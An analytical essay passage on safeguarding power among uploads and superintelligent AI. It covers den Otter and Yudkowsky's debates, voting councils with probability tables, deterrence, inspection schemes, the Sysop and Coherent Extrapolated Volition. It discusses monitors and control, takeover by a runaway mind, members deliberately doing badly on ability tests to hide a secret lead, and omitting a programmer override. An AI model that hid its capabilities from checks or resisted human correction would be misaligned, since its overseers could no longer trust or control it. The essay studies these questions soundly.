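A project that doubted whether any single upload would stay good could upload several people and have them check one another. It could form a council that held power jointly and acted only when enough members voted to, but the council would go wrong if most of its members did, or if one of them found a way to act alone. It could instead give power separately to several rivals, each of whom would behave for fear of the others, though this would be safe only while none of them got far ahead. Or it could run many copies of the person it trusted most, but the copies would share whatever faults the original had.

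### Den Otter's plan for synchronised uploading

In July 1999, den Otter told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that a group of people should upload at the same time and then enhance themselves in step, so that none of them got ahead. He thought the group could have almost any number of members, whether 6, 600 or 6,000, provided that a good security system stopped anyone from enhancing himself in secret.

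His plan did not require the uploads to be good people, and he expected them to be selfish. He thought they might fight for supremacy but would more likely reach a compromise. He also argued that everyone else would benefit. If the uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others would not risk a deadly conflict over it. If enhancement changed them all beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than under a superhuman AI. He put the chance of survival at probably better than 10 percent for everybody, and at up to 50 percent for those who took part.

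Other people on the same mailing lists also thought that having many uploads would be safer. In the March 1999 thread about Yudkowsky's AI plans, Michael Lorrey suggested testing the first uploads and hard-wiring restrictions into them until there were about 10,000, enough to offset any one of them. His plan and Eugen Leitl's 2002 sketch on SL4 would both let some people upload before others, so they need the early uploads to accept limits. Den Otter avoided that by having everyone start together, but this is much harder to organise.

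It would also be expensive. At 20,000 chips per emulation, six uploads would need 120,000 chips, which a large company could supply. Six hundred would need 12 million, or 30 percent of the AI chips the LessWrong memo expects to exist at the end of 2026. Six thousand would need three times that entire stock. Scanning 600 people would also cost at least $6 trillion if each brain map after the first cost tens of billions of dollars, as Schons estimates at today's prices.

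### Why one member would probably get ahead

Yudkowsky saw no chance of uploading millions of people and keeping their intelligence synchronised. In March 2000, he argued that enhancement is a runaway process, because each improvement helps a mind find the next one. The first upload able to rewrite her own source code would leave the others behind. He thought she would then feel compelled to build a governing AI at once, before anybody else could build a different one. She would feel this even if she had kept her original character, so choosing kind people to upload would not prevent it.

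Whether a small lead grows depends on how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. Let x be a member's ability, with 1 as the normal starting point, and let r be a constant. Two simple possibilities are

dx/dt = rx and dx/dt = rx².

If one member starts 1 percent ahead, the equation on the left has both growing exponentially, with the leader always 1 percent ahead. Under the equation on the right, a member who starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − rx₀t) after time t. When the slower member reaches 50 times her starting ability, the leader is at 99 times that same starting level. Soon afterwards the leader's ability grows without limit, while the slower member has improved only about a hundredfold. Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, but perhaps not before the leader had won. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the equation on the right, and nobody knows which equation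 better describes an emulated brain.

Members could become unequal in capability even without a runaway, because the same upgrade would not help every brain equally. If two members started out equally capable, and each upgrade made one 6 percent more capable and the other 5 percent, the first would be about 2.6 times as capable as the second after 100 upgrades.

Den Otter conceded much of this. In August 1999, he told Yudkowsky that AIs without minds of their own might keep the members together up to a certain level, but that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself", unless the uploads chose to merge. He defended the plan as a fighting chance, which was better than surrender to an AI. On his own account, synchronisation would only delay the split. The delay would be valuable if the members used it to set up a lasting arrangement, such as a treaty they could enforce.

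Yudkowsky cited an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that a huge project could upload one person by about 2040. He judged that uploading crowds of people would require mass-market technology, available from around 2060. Den Otter would therefore have to make sure that nobody, inside or outside the group, enhanced themselves for the 20 years in between. A group of six could start much earlier, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a smaller group is less likely to get hold of the technology.

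### Rivals who deter one another

Den Otter expected the uploads to keep the peace as nuclear powers do, through mutual assured destruction. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a thousand uploads, each on its own hardware. If the laws of physics gave defence an absolute advantage, all thousand would be safe, but Yudkowsky thought this extremely unlikely because the historical trend favoured attack. Without that advantage, they would fight until one controlled everything, and each would start with a 0.1 percent chance of winning. Den Otter replied that deterrence was perhaps "not a very stable system", but that neither was an AI that kept changing itself.

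He preferred equals partly because he could bargain with them. He told Yudkowsky that an upload can outsmart or make deals with other uploads, but a human cannot do either with a vastly superior AI.

Uploads with equal power would have a reason to settle rather than fight. Yudkowsky asked den Otter whether he would rather have a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it, and den Otter chose the guaranteed share. Yudkowsky thought that a thousand times as much matter would not bring a thousand times as much fun. People who think this way would do worse, on average, by gambling their share in an even fight. An altruist may be harder to satisfy, because she might believe she could help twice as many people with twice the resources. A group of altruists with different ideas of the good could therefore be more willing to fight than a group of selfish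 people who each want a comfortable life.

By late March 2000, Yudkowsky accepted that deterrence might work among fully enhanced uploads, and put the chance that physics allowed it at 20 to 40 percent. Deterrence would require either that defence beat attack or that victims could detect an unstoppable attack early enough to launch an equally unstoppable reply. His main objection was that the group could never reach that point. At every stage of enhancement, the members would have to avoid both a runaway and a situation in which whoever struck first would win. If there were 100 stages, each with a 2 percent chance of giving somebody a decisive advantage, the chance of getting through them all would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

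If uploads ran faster than humans, peace between them would be shorter for everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that if wars and revolutions came at their usual intervals on the timescale of digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. If deterrence between uploads broke down once in every 200 years of their experience, it would break down every 40 calendar years at five times human speed and every two years at 100 times.

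Attacks on computers also differ from nuclear attacks in ways that weaken deterrence. A bomb destroys much of what the attacker might want, but a hacker who replaces the minds on a rival's machines gains the machines intact. Victims may also be unable to tell who attacked them, and without knowing that they cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. Bostrom and Shulman raise both points, though they are unsure whether identifying attackers will become easier or harder.

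Hanson gave a less military reason to expect peace. He noted that short people could try to kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, partly because blond people might be the next target and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Subgroups rarely revolt when they live and trade among everyone else, and violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted uploads to share ordinary people's jobs, markets and institutions. His argument works best in a large society where people belong to many overlapping groups. Five uploads, each on its own computer and expecting to be attacked, would have few of these ties.

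### A council that acts by majority vote

In March 2000, den Otter suggested another safeguard to Yudkowsky. He argued that anyone building a governing mind should build 3 to 10 of them and carry out only commands that a majority of them voted for, much as passenger jets and the Space Shuttle relied on several computers. He called this an "Assembly of Independent Powers", and joked that its members might begin by trying to assassinate each other. He was discussing artificial minds, but the safeguard could equally apply to uploads.

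A vote protects people only if no member can act without it. The project would have to lock the computers, money and machinery behind controls that needed several members' approval, like the divided key that could protect a stored scan. Suppose that it did this with five members, and that each has an independent 0.8 chance of staying trustworthy. The number is invented, but it shows how the structure of the council matters:

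P(at least three trustworthy) = 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

P(all five trustworthy) = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A single upload has a 20 percent chance of failure. The council cuts this to 6 percent if action needs a majority, but raises it to 67 percent if one defector could seize control. Adding members widens the gap. With nine members, the chance of a trustworthy majority is 98 percent, but the chance that all nine are trustworthy is only 13 percent. Den Otter's groups had no voting rule, so they would need nearly perfect members whenever a single defector could win. For an even chance that all 6,000 were trustworthy, each member would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable.

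The members may also have a fault in common. Suppose a shared flaw corrupts all five one time in ten. To keep each member's overall reliability at 0.8, each must be trustworthy with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, when the flaw is absent. The probability of a trustworthy majority then falls to 0.9 × 0.988 ≈ 0.89, and the probability that all five are trustworthy rises to 0.9 × 0.555 ≈ 0.50. The second figure rises because failures now tend to happen together, which leaves more cases with none. Five identical copies of one person would be the extreme case of such shared failure.

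| Members of the council | Chance of a trustworthy majority | Chance that all five are trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Five people with independent faults | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Five people with a shared flaw one time in ten | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Five copies of one person, all sound or all unsound | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Adding members does not protect against the shared flaw, so even a council of thousands would fail one time in ten. Voting also doesn't help if each member is more likely to be bad than good. If each of five members has a 0.4 chance of being trustworthy, the chance of a trustworthy majority is only 0.32.

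A project could also require more than three votes, which makes it harder for bad members to act but easier for them to block the good ones. The figures below are for five independent members.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that the untrustworthy members have enough votes | Chance that the trustworthy members have enough votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6% | 94% |
| Four | 0.7% | 74% |
| Five | 0.03% | 33% |

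A high voting threshold suits decisions that can wait, such as approving a member's next upgrade, but would be dangerous for urgent ones, such as stopping an attack. The council might therefore let any two members pause an upgrade but require four to resume it.

These calculations leave out some of what happens in a real council. Two untrustworthy members may want different things and vote against each other, which makes the council safer than it appears in the tables. But a more capable member might persuade the rest of something false, and then the five votes would no longer be independent.

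### Minds built alike

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the Assembly. He asked what a designer could do with a group of minds that she could not do with one, and thought people trust committees only because they are used to human politics. In his message of 26 March, he described the hope behind a committee as the idea that everyone's "willful blindness" would somehow add up to trustworthiness. He argued that designers who wanted redundancy should put several versions of each internal part inside one mind, and that several individuals with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble".

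This is a good argument about machines designed from scratch, but engineers cannot yet build three versions of a human conscience into one brain. They can choose three people to upload. People also have different blind spots, so a lawyer, a nurse and a former prisoner might notice different abuses. A project could look for members who disagree about politics and religion but have all treated others well.

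Uploads would still be alike in important ways. All would have human brains, so if power tends to make people selfish, as the Swiss experiments suggest, it could affect them all. They would probably also run on the same software, so a wrong plasticity rule that slowly made one upload less caring could do the same to every member, however varied their backgrounds. Four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran identical programs, so engineers added a fifth with separately written software in case the four shared an error. A council might likewise run some members on an emulator that another team had built from different experiments. This would be expensive, but it might do more to make members independent of one another than doubling their number would.

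### Selection for people willing to copy themselves

A project might choose its members carefully and then lose control over which of them multiplied. Suppose one of five members doubled the number of her copies every month while the others made none. If she could obtain the 160,000 chips needed to run them, there would be eight of her after three months, twice as many as the other four members combined.

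Hanson expected market forces to favour such people. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not mind whether there are more people like her. She would agree to be copied if the copy could repay the loan for its computer and still earn enough to make its life worth living. She would keep agreeing until wages fell close to the lowest that any such upload would accept. Other lawyers would lose their jobs, and copies of her would make up a large share of those who remained. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

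This selects for people who are willing to work for very little, who value life even when it is hard, and who have an unusual attitude to death. Many people would refuse a venture that would probably fail and leave a copy unable to pay for its computer. Others would regard the loss of that copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much, since their other copies would carry on. Hanson expected evolution to favour the second group, and lenders to speed this up by looking for borrowers with these values. He develops the same picture in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, organised into clans, and to routinely make short-lived copies for single tasks.

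This process does not favour kindness. An altruistic upload might copy herself freely to do more good, but she might also refuse to create people whose lives would be bad, and less scrupulous uploads would then outnumber her. Some writers fear that uploads would even remove their own humour and empathy to reproduce faster, though others doubt that a mind could lose these without becoming worse at its work.

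Such a market is impossible for now, because running an emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, which few workers could earn. A project that owned the only uploads could also forbid copying. Selection would become a serious danger once hardware was cheap and several groups or countries had their own uploads.

### Copies that act as one body

In 1999, den Otter proposed testing upgrades on slow-running copies of himself, then deleting the copies or merging with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines what could happen if copies did not mind being deleted. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

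Shulman gave several reasons why someone might accept deletion. She might believe, like many philosophers, that she survives in any mind sufficiently like hers, so that being replaced by a copy saved last night is no worse than losing the memory of an evening. Or she might think that deletion is death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggested that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects each time. Someone who judges acts only by their results might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good. Altruists may therefore be among the people most likely to form a superorganism.

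Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make her copies loyal to each other. If she is about to split into two people and cares equally about both, she will want each of them to care about the other.

Such a group could limit value drift, which is its most useful feature for the question of trust. Its operators could thoroughly test one saved version, run copies of it briefly, and replace each with a fresh copy before its values had time to change. If copies were replaced weekly, a hidden fault that removed 0.1 percent of an upload's readiness to help each day would remove no more than 0.7 percent from any copy.

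The drawback of this method is that no copy could learn from long experience. Each would have to rely on notes left by its predecessors, and a false note could mislead a series of copies. The method also makes enhancement harder. A project that wanted a more capable mind would have to save and test a new version after each upgrade, and would face all the problems of judging an upgraded upload.

Hanson discussed the proposal in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. The post includes Shulman's argument that sharing values would take few resources, because a large mind needs little space to store its values, and using one record of them throughout a system should take no more resources than using many. A human brain has no separate record of its values, so a superorganism of uploads would have to copy whole minds to share them. The conclusion still holds, because uploads are easy to copy.

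### What copies cannot correct

Copies of the same person could be good at detecting changes in one another. If a hacker altered one, or a hardware fault damaged it, the others would know how it should behave and could compare its state with theirs. But they would be almost useless against a flaw the original person already had. If she was vain, or too sure that she knew what was good for other people, every copy would be too, and a unanimous vote among a thousand of them would be no more reliable than her own opinion.

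An enemy could also exploit the copies' similarity. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone who perfected an attack on one copy could then use it on the entire clan. A lie that fooled one copy would probably fool them all, whereas in a mixed council another member might see through it.

Letting the copies live apart for some years might make them better judges of one another. Hanson noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and he expected an upload in a family of a million to try hard to be different, including in her values. Such differences would bring in some independent opinions, but they would also be value drift, so a project could not have copies that were both perfectly stable and independent-minded.

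A superorganism would be especially hard to deter. Shulman describes two hostile powers with weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack would wipe out the victim, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe, since each would have a 90 percent chance of dying. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware and might regard its losses as routine. Threats to punish individuals would fail for the same reason. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that laws might have to threaten the group's goals or penalise whoever created it. If the superorganism were altruistic, threatening its goals would mean threatening the people it wanted to help.

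Shulman thought such groups of loyal copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with as many as one officer for every other resident. They could defend a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. He concluded that superorganisms make it easier for a single power to control the world. He thought such control would be bad if that power had bad values, but would prevent the ruthless competition that might otherwise destroy human values. He therefore wanted people to choose, test and cultivate the earliest emulations with great care.

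### Votes for copies

If each running copy had a vote, an upload could win an election by copying herself. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, though he added that large families of copies would find it easy to choose a representative. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one vote per person or regulate the creation of minds.

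Roger Dearnaley proposes another rule in *3. Uploading*, an essay on LessWrong. Each biological person would have one vote, which that person's uploads would inherit and have to divide among themselves. If the scan left the original alive, the original would share it too. Nobody could then gain votes by copying themselves, so the member who made eight copies of herself would still have one vote in five.

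Under the rule, copies who have lived apart for 30 years would have to agree on how to use or split one vote, even if they disagreed about everything else. The rule also doesn't cover a generic emulation, which has no single original whose vote it could inherit. Equal votes would also not make council members equal if one of them ran ten times as fast or had more copies to do her research and write her speeches.

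Dearnaley would extend the same rule from votes to rights and moral worth, so that all the copies together counted as one person. This is much harder to accept. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same mind twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, torturing a thousand copies is far worse than torturing one, however few votes they have. A society could avoid the problem by protecting every copy fully while limiting their combined vote. Bostrom and Shulman allow for this. They say that minds with equal moral status may have unequal political power, and give the example of copies made illegally in large numbers.

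Dearnaley thinks that uploads must have votes because a technological society cannot risk having people who are angry and skilled enough to sabotage it. A reader replied that the owners of the computers could switch troublemakers off, or copy them less often. That is probably true while the uploads depend on those owners, but an upload who could be switched off for voting would gain little from having a vote.

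### Keeping the members in step

A council or a group of rivals would need some way to stop a member from getting ahead. Limiting computing power would be the easiest to enforce, because an upload who wanted to run faster or make copies would need thousands more chips, which the others could count. Limiting intelligence would be harder, because a member could improve her mind without using more hardware. Ability tests would not reliably reveal this, since someone who wanted a secret lead would deliberately do badly.

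If all the members ran on one computer, its operators could give each of them the same resources and pause everyone at once, but whoever took over that computer would control them all. Running them on separate computers would prevent such a takeover, but would let each member prepare an attack or an upgrade out of the others' sight.

The members could appoint a referee. In late 1999, Yudkowsky offered to be uploaded but not enhanced, and to judge whether the others were advancing together. He said he could write an AI to do the job if den Otter distrusted him. Den Otter answered that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in the AI's source code, so using the AI would still require trusting him, though den Otter thought him more trustworthy than most people. An unenhanced referee would also fall too far behind to understand the minds he was meant to compare.

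Shulman's answer was to let the rivals inspect each other. Each would contribute copies to a joint team, which would run inside a program that everyone could examine and no one could tamper with. The team would have access to every rival's territory and could warn the world of a violation. Its messages would be short and public, so that no inspector could smuggle out secrets. The operators would also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they forgot whatever else they had seen. Each rival could then open its computers to inspection without showing its enemies how to attack it.

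Such inspections could enforce a rule that nobody takes another upgrade until the slowest member has caught up and the others have checked her. The rule would work best while the members were still close to human ability, when inspectors could understand what they saw. But it would hold the group to the pace of its slowest member, which could let an outside rival overtake them all.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could also create "treaty bots", artificial minds committed to enforcing an agreement. If one side is better at programming, the weaker side should design the bot and the stronger side should inspect it, because the stronger side could hide a trick that the weaker one would miss. This fails if the weaker side cannot build a capable enough bot.

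Dearnaley is among those who think that only a more capable, trustworthy AI could act as referee. Once the members' intelligence differed by more than a factor of two or three, he would require a referee at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, though he offers no evidence for those numbers. The members would be giving the referee more power than any of them had, so they would need to know that it would not favour itself.

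## Goals that do not depend on who holds them

A group of uploads could rely on a referee more safely if none of the referee's goals referred to the referee itself. In his March 2000 debate with den Otter, Yudkowsky called such goals "observer-unbiased" and argued that a machine could have them. If he was right, it would matter less which machine or person had the most power, since anyone who held the same goal would try to bring about the same world. But a goal that does not depend on who holds it can still be unfair or cruel, so the idea needs an exact definition.

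### A test for observer-independence

Let u(w, i) be how good world w is by a given goal when agent i holds it. The goal is observer-independent if, for every world w and any two agents i and j,

u(w, i) = u(w, j).

The goal "that I survive" depends on who holds it. If Alice lives and Bob dies, the goal is met if Alice holds it but not if Bob does. The goal "that people survive" does not depend on its holder, because the number of survivors is the same whoever counts them.

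Imagining a mind being copied is a quick way to check whether its goals depend on who holds them. Suppose Alice is a selfish upload, and her operators make a second copy but have enough chips to run only one. Both copies would state their goal as "that I keep running", but each would mean itself, so they would want different outcomes and might fight over the chips. If Alice wanted only that as many people as possible live well, both copies would want the chips to go to whichever of them could help more, though they might disagree about the factual question of which one that was.

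Copies can agree with each other even when their goal is not observer-independent. Alice might care about everyone who began as Alice, as members of Shulman's superorganisms might, and her copies would then work together perfectly. But if Bob held the same goal, he would favour everyone who began as Bob, so the goal does not meet the full definition.

Observer-independence does not guarantee fairness either. "Let Alice rule" passes the test, since Bob would work to put Alice in charge if he adopted it. A fair goal must meet a further condition. Since the value of a world no longer depends on the holder, write it as U(w), and let πw be the same world after some people have completely exchanged places, including their bodies, talents and possessions. The goal treats people alike if

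U(πw) = U(w)

for every such exchange. Economists call this condition anonymity.

| Goal | Same whoever holds it? | Same if people exchange places? |
|---|---|---|
| That I rule | No | No |
| That Alice rules | Yes | No |
| That the tallest person rules | Yes | Yes |
| That everyone suffers equally | Yes | Yes |
| That everyone lives well | Yes | Yes |

The goal "that the tallest person rules" passes because if Bob took Alice's place, he would take on her height as well as her position as ruler. If Alice is the tallest, she can therefore favour herself by proposing this goal without naming herself. A goal can also pass both tests and still be terrible, as universal suffering does. These tests can rule out some kinds of favouritism, but someone still has to decide what is good.

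### Looking for a morality that nobody has to write

As a young man, Yudkowsky hoped to avoid that decision. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he traces this hope to a mistake he made at sixteen about how morality works. He had concluded that he needed only to build a powerful self-improving machine and leave it to act on its own.

His design of the late 1990s relied on "interim goals". Yudkowsky explained in March 1999 that an AI could start with no goals at all and assume only that one option in each choice is "most correct". The assumption works like a bet. Suppose there is a chance p that something is worth doing, in which case option A is worth V_A and option B is worth V_B. If nothing is worth doing, both are worth zero. The difference in expected value is then

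p(V_A − V_B) + (1 − p)(0 − 0) = p(V_A − V_B).

If nothing matters, no action is better than any other, so a machine can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. Even a machine that thought it likely that nothing matters would therefore have a reason to find out what might matter.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out the missing possibility that a goal may have value only to the agent that holds it. There might then be a u(w, i) for each agent but no single U(w) for them all. Yudkowsky replied the same day that Fabulich could add "to the AI" after "most correct" if he wished. With that change, the machine could still choose, but other people would have no reason to welcome its choices.

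Yudkowsky said in that reply that he had separated interim goals from objective morality, but he still believed that such a morality might exist. In March 2000, he told den Otter that a mind above some level of intelligence could see the objectively correct moral decision, and that any human who was smart enough would agree. Such a morality would automatically be observer-independent, just as 2 + 3 is 5 no matter who does the sum.

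A mind whose goals did not depend on who held them would not necessarily be safe for humans. Yudkowsky accepted that if he and den Otter were superintelligent and an objective mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. Den Otter had already said that such agreement among superior minds would be little comfort to the "lower life forms" they took apart.

### The Sysop

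Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, proposed building a "Sysop", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He wanted it to have something good to do even if no objective morality turned up. In that case, "for lack of anything better to do", it would follow instructions to let everyone upload and enhance themselves but stop them from harming each other. To enforce this, the Sysop would stay more intelligent than any of them, and would probably let them act on the physical world only through an interface it controlled. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive, since a request that harmed nobody would go through as easily as if the user were the Sysop.

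Den Otter objected that all known goals depend on an observer. Yudkowsky then corrected his wording, saying he had meant that observer-*biased* goals, which favour whoever holds them, are products of evolution. He argued that even if every goal must belong to some observer, it need not favour that observer. He saw no more reason for an AI to favour itself than to favour den Otter or "some quark somewhere". The Sysop would give its users equal service, so its goal would meet the fairness condition too.

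He also argued that selfish people should want a Sysop. A thousand uploads who feared each other would need a peace treaty, and they could not trust any human to enforce it. A Sysop could divide resources equally and run every upload inside software that none could break out of. He put the chance that a Sysop would work at 10 to 70 percent, and admitted he had pulled his earlier figure of 30 percent "out of thin air". Den Otter accepted the range as reasonable but thought the odds were terrible.

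An objective morality could still overrule the plan's instructions to protect people, if the Sysop found one. Den Otter asked whether the Sysop would rank the truth above protecting humans. Yudkowsky answered that if the truth dictated actions, the Sysop would follow it, and that any goals it found to be false would disappear. He had considered having the AI pause before it could discover an objective morality, so that it could first upload everyone and give them about two million years of experience. He doubted that the AI would stay paused, because an AI unsure what was right would want to improve itself until it knew.

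In September 2000, Yudkowsky described how his own goals had changed along with his AI design. When he thought a machine needed only interim goals, he would have said that he had only interim goals too. Once he had a second set of goals, in case life had no objective meaning, he thought he could build an AI with the same two-part system. This is weak evidence that the design would work, since a machine might not respond to an argument as he had.

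### Making it not matter who the programmers are

The Sysop's instructions came from one man's idea of a happy outcome for humanity, and another programmer might have chosen differently. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky set a much higher standard. A "truly perfect" friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. In June 2002, Yudkowsky said that the book was meant to explain how to make sure "it doesn't matter who the programmers are".

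This aim requires a machine to end up with the same goal whichever competent programmer programs it. Observer-independence alone does not achieve this. If Alice programs a machine to let Alice rule and Bob programs one to let Bob rule, each goal is observer-independent, but which goal the machine has depends entirely on who programmed it.

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a hypothetical planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. Programmers from either party would build the same machine if they gave it the goal of preventing accidents instead of their own party's rule. This method works only if people share the deeper aim, and many moral disputes are about the aims themselves.

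For harder cases, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to study the causes of its programmers' moral judgements. Some would be personal, while others, such as joy at helping someone, would be common to nearly all humans. The AI could replace a programmer's own level of that feeling with a typical or maximum level, and ask the programmers whether the resulting morality was better than theirs. By repeating this, it could come to rely on what humans have in common. He thought that programmers stood in for humanity, and would be "stealing" the future if they left their private morals in the machine. If several moralities were equally good, he thought they should have the AI pick a typical one rather than the one closest to their own.

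### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2002, Yudkowsky was leaning towards an AI with its own morality, because he doubted that following a majority vote counted as having a morality. By 2004 he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want. He no longer relied on programmers to recognise a better morality, since even the wisest people alive might be wrong, and their descendants might outgrow their beliefs.

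Yudkowsky illustrated "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. Fred may also want to kill Steve out of hatred, while believing that hatred never justifies killing and hoping to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would reject the killing if he became that person.

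Coherent Extrapolated Volition applies this reasoning to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, came closer to being the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where their wishes agreed. Three quantities would limit how far it trusted a prediction:

- **Spread** is how uncertain the prediction is.
- **Muddle** is how far a person's wishes contradict each other.
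- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now.

These limits would restrict positive action more than prevention. Suppose the AI is 80 percent sure that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. It should not make everyone eat cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Strength of feeling would also matter, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might block a weak, confused wish held by 60 percent.

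Under the plan, the AI would first find out what sort of system people want, rather than provide a complete government, and it could then rewrite or replace itself. The result might be something like a Sysop, with a few simple background rules that everyone could learn, but the programmers would not decide that in advance. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

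People's individual wishes may be selfish, but a machine could still combine them into an observer-independent goal. In the simplest version, with n people on the list,

U(w) = u(w, 1) + u(w, 2) + … + u(w, n).

Each term in the sum depends on one person's point of view, but the total is the same whoever calculates it. Yudkowsky's method would weigh wishes in a more complicated way, but it also favors nobody among those whose wishes it counts. It does favor them over everyone left out, since he started with the billions of humans then alive, and they would decide whether to include chimpanzees.

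### What if the Sysop changed its mind?

Den Otter's main worry was that a protector might stop protecting. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine whose goal was to protect humans would not kill them for threatening that goal. Den Otter replied that a glitch, or some unknown feature of alien minds, could make the Sysop drop its instructions, after which killing people might serve some new purpose. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who survived the first few hours would be safe forever, but Den Otter pointed out that the machine could experience thousands or millions of years in a few hours.

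He also told Yudkowsky that a mind with no self would probably do nothing. If it did have goals, he argued, it would need to survive to achieve them, so it would seek control, treat other minds as threats and end up selfish. The last step does not follow, because a machine that wants people to live well has a reason to protect itself only as far as that helps them. It might still go wrong without becoming selfish, for example by taking away people's freedom to keep them safe, a danger Yudkowsky recognised in 2004.

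Den Otter asked Yudkowsky, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He compared the plan to a government putting chips in people's heads to correct their behaviour, and he doubted that greater intelligence made such control acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that the chips would be intolerable because humans are corruptible, and that an AI would be no more likely to become corrupt than a robot would be to lust after women. He had considered a programmer override but thought the anxiety it caused would do more harm than leaving it out.

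This reply deals with only one reason for betrayal. An observer-independent goal gives a machine no motive to enrich itself, but people could still choose the wrong goal or fail to install it. Den Otter stressed that uploads could at least bargain with a rival of about their own strength. They could also outvote one member of a council. They could do neither with a Sysop that had taken control. Den Otter would accept a Sysop only as a temporary measure in a desperate emergency, perhaps one that would bring everyone to about the same level and then shut itself down.

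By 2004, Yudkowsky had moved somewhat closer to his view. He proposed that a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted result and approve or reject it before anyone irrevocably started the machine. Until then, the programmers could also stop the project, but they could not steer it. This would help against an error visible in the forecast, but not against a change that came a thousand years later.

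### Someone has to write the first version

Yudkowsky accepted that programmers cannot remove their own influence by handing decisions to humanity, because doing so is also a decision. Programmers choose whose minds to examine, how far to extrapolate them and what counts as agreement. Different choices might lead to different final systems, each with inhabitants who would approve of it.

Yudkowsky tried to limit this influence by asking programmers to take only advice that they could accept from anyone. If someone called Dennis said that Dennis should own the world, Yudkowsky would delete the name and see what general policy remained. He also imagined an al-Qaeda team clever enough to build a safe AI, and asked what advice they would want an atheist American Jew to follow if he were building one. They could not usefully tell him to implement the Qur'an. They might tell him to distrust his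 present beliefs and include all of humanity, and they would then have a reason to do the same.

"Let the tallest person rule" names nobody but still favors one person, so deleting names from a goal would not be enough to make it impartial. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in giving more weight to wise and kind people. Any programmer who defined wisdom for the machine would be taking over the world "by proxy", he wrote, even if the definition mentioned nobody.

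Programmers could also keep changing the method until they liked the answer. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, while choosing among 16 gives them four. But bits measure only the number of options, and one choice between freedom and slavery would matter far more than many choices between trivial alternatives.

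The choice of whose wishes to count may matter even more. Yudkowsky suggested that if the machine extrapolated an infant's wishes strictly from the infant's own mind, it might turn the child into something other than an adult human, because only the child's parents and genes direct it toward adulthood. He wanted the whole population to settle such cases. He also thought a collective system could later decide to leave individuals alone, but one that began by giving each person absolute control could never be revised. People who think some rights should not be open to a vote have reason to reject this collective approach.

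### When people's wishes conflict

*How to get that Friendly Singularity* (Porter, 2009) describes a related plan in which an AI works out the goals that underlie human decision-making and then turns itself into an ideal moral agent for our species. A commenter replied that humans have no common set of goals, and that people who controlled a child's upbringing and brain could raise it to want almost anything. He concluded that anyone building a world-conquering AI could only hope to enforce his own values. Another participant answered that several cooperating AIs with different values would be equivalent to one AI with a mixture of those values. A builder who objects to forcing his will on others can include that objection among his own values.

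People's wishes can be mixed even when they conflict, but Coherent Extrapolated Volition would act only on wishes that agree. Yudkowsky thought more wishes would agree than people expect. Some conflicts come from mistakes about facts, and some from impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while the wishes of people who care about everyone are compatible and add up.

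Nobody has tested whether this would happen across a whole population. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20 percent of people turn out to care about fairness. Even if the voting treated every human alike, the other 80 percent might vote to exclude that minority, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings.

He would not write in a bill of rights to prevent it. He said that if he dared to write down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he would be imposing his own judgement on everybody. The Last Judge could refuse to proceed. This position is consistent, but it leaves the victims depending on one person's veto. Even an imperfect, short rule against torture might be safer than none.

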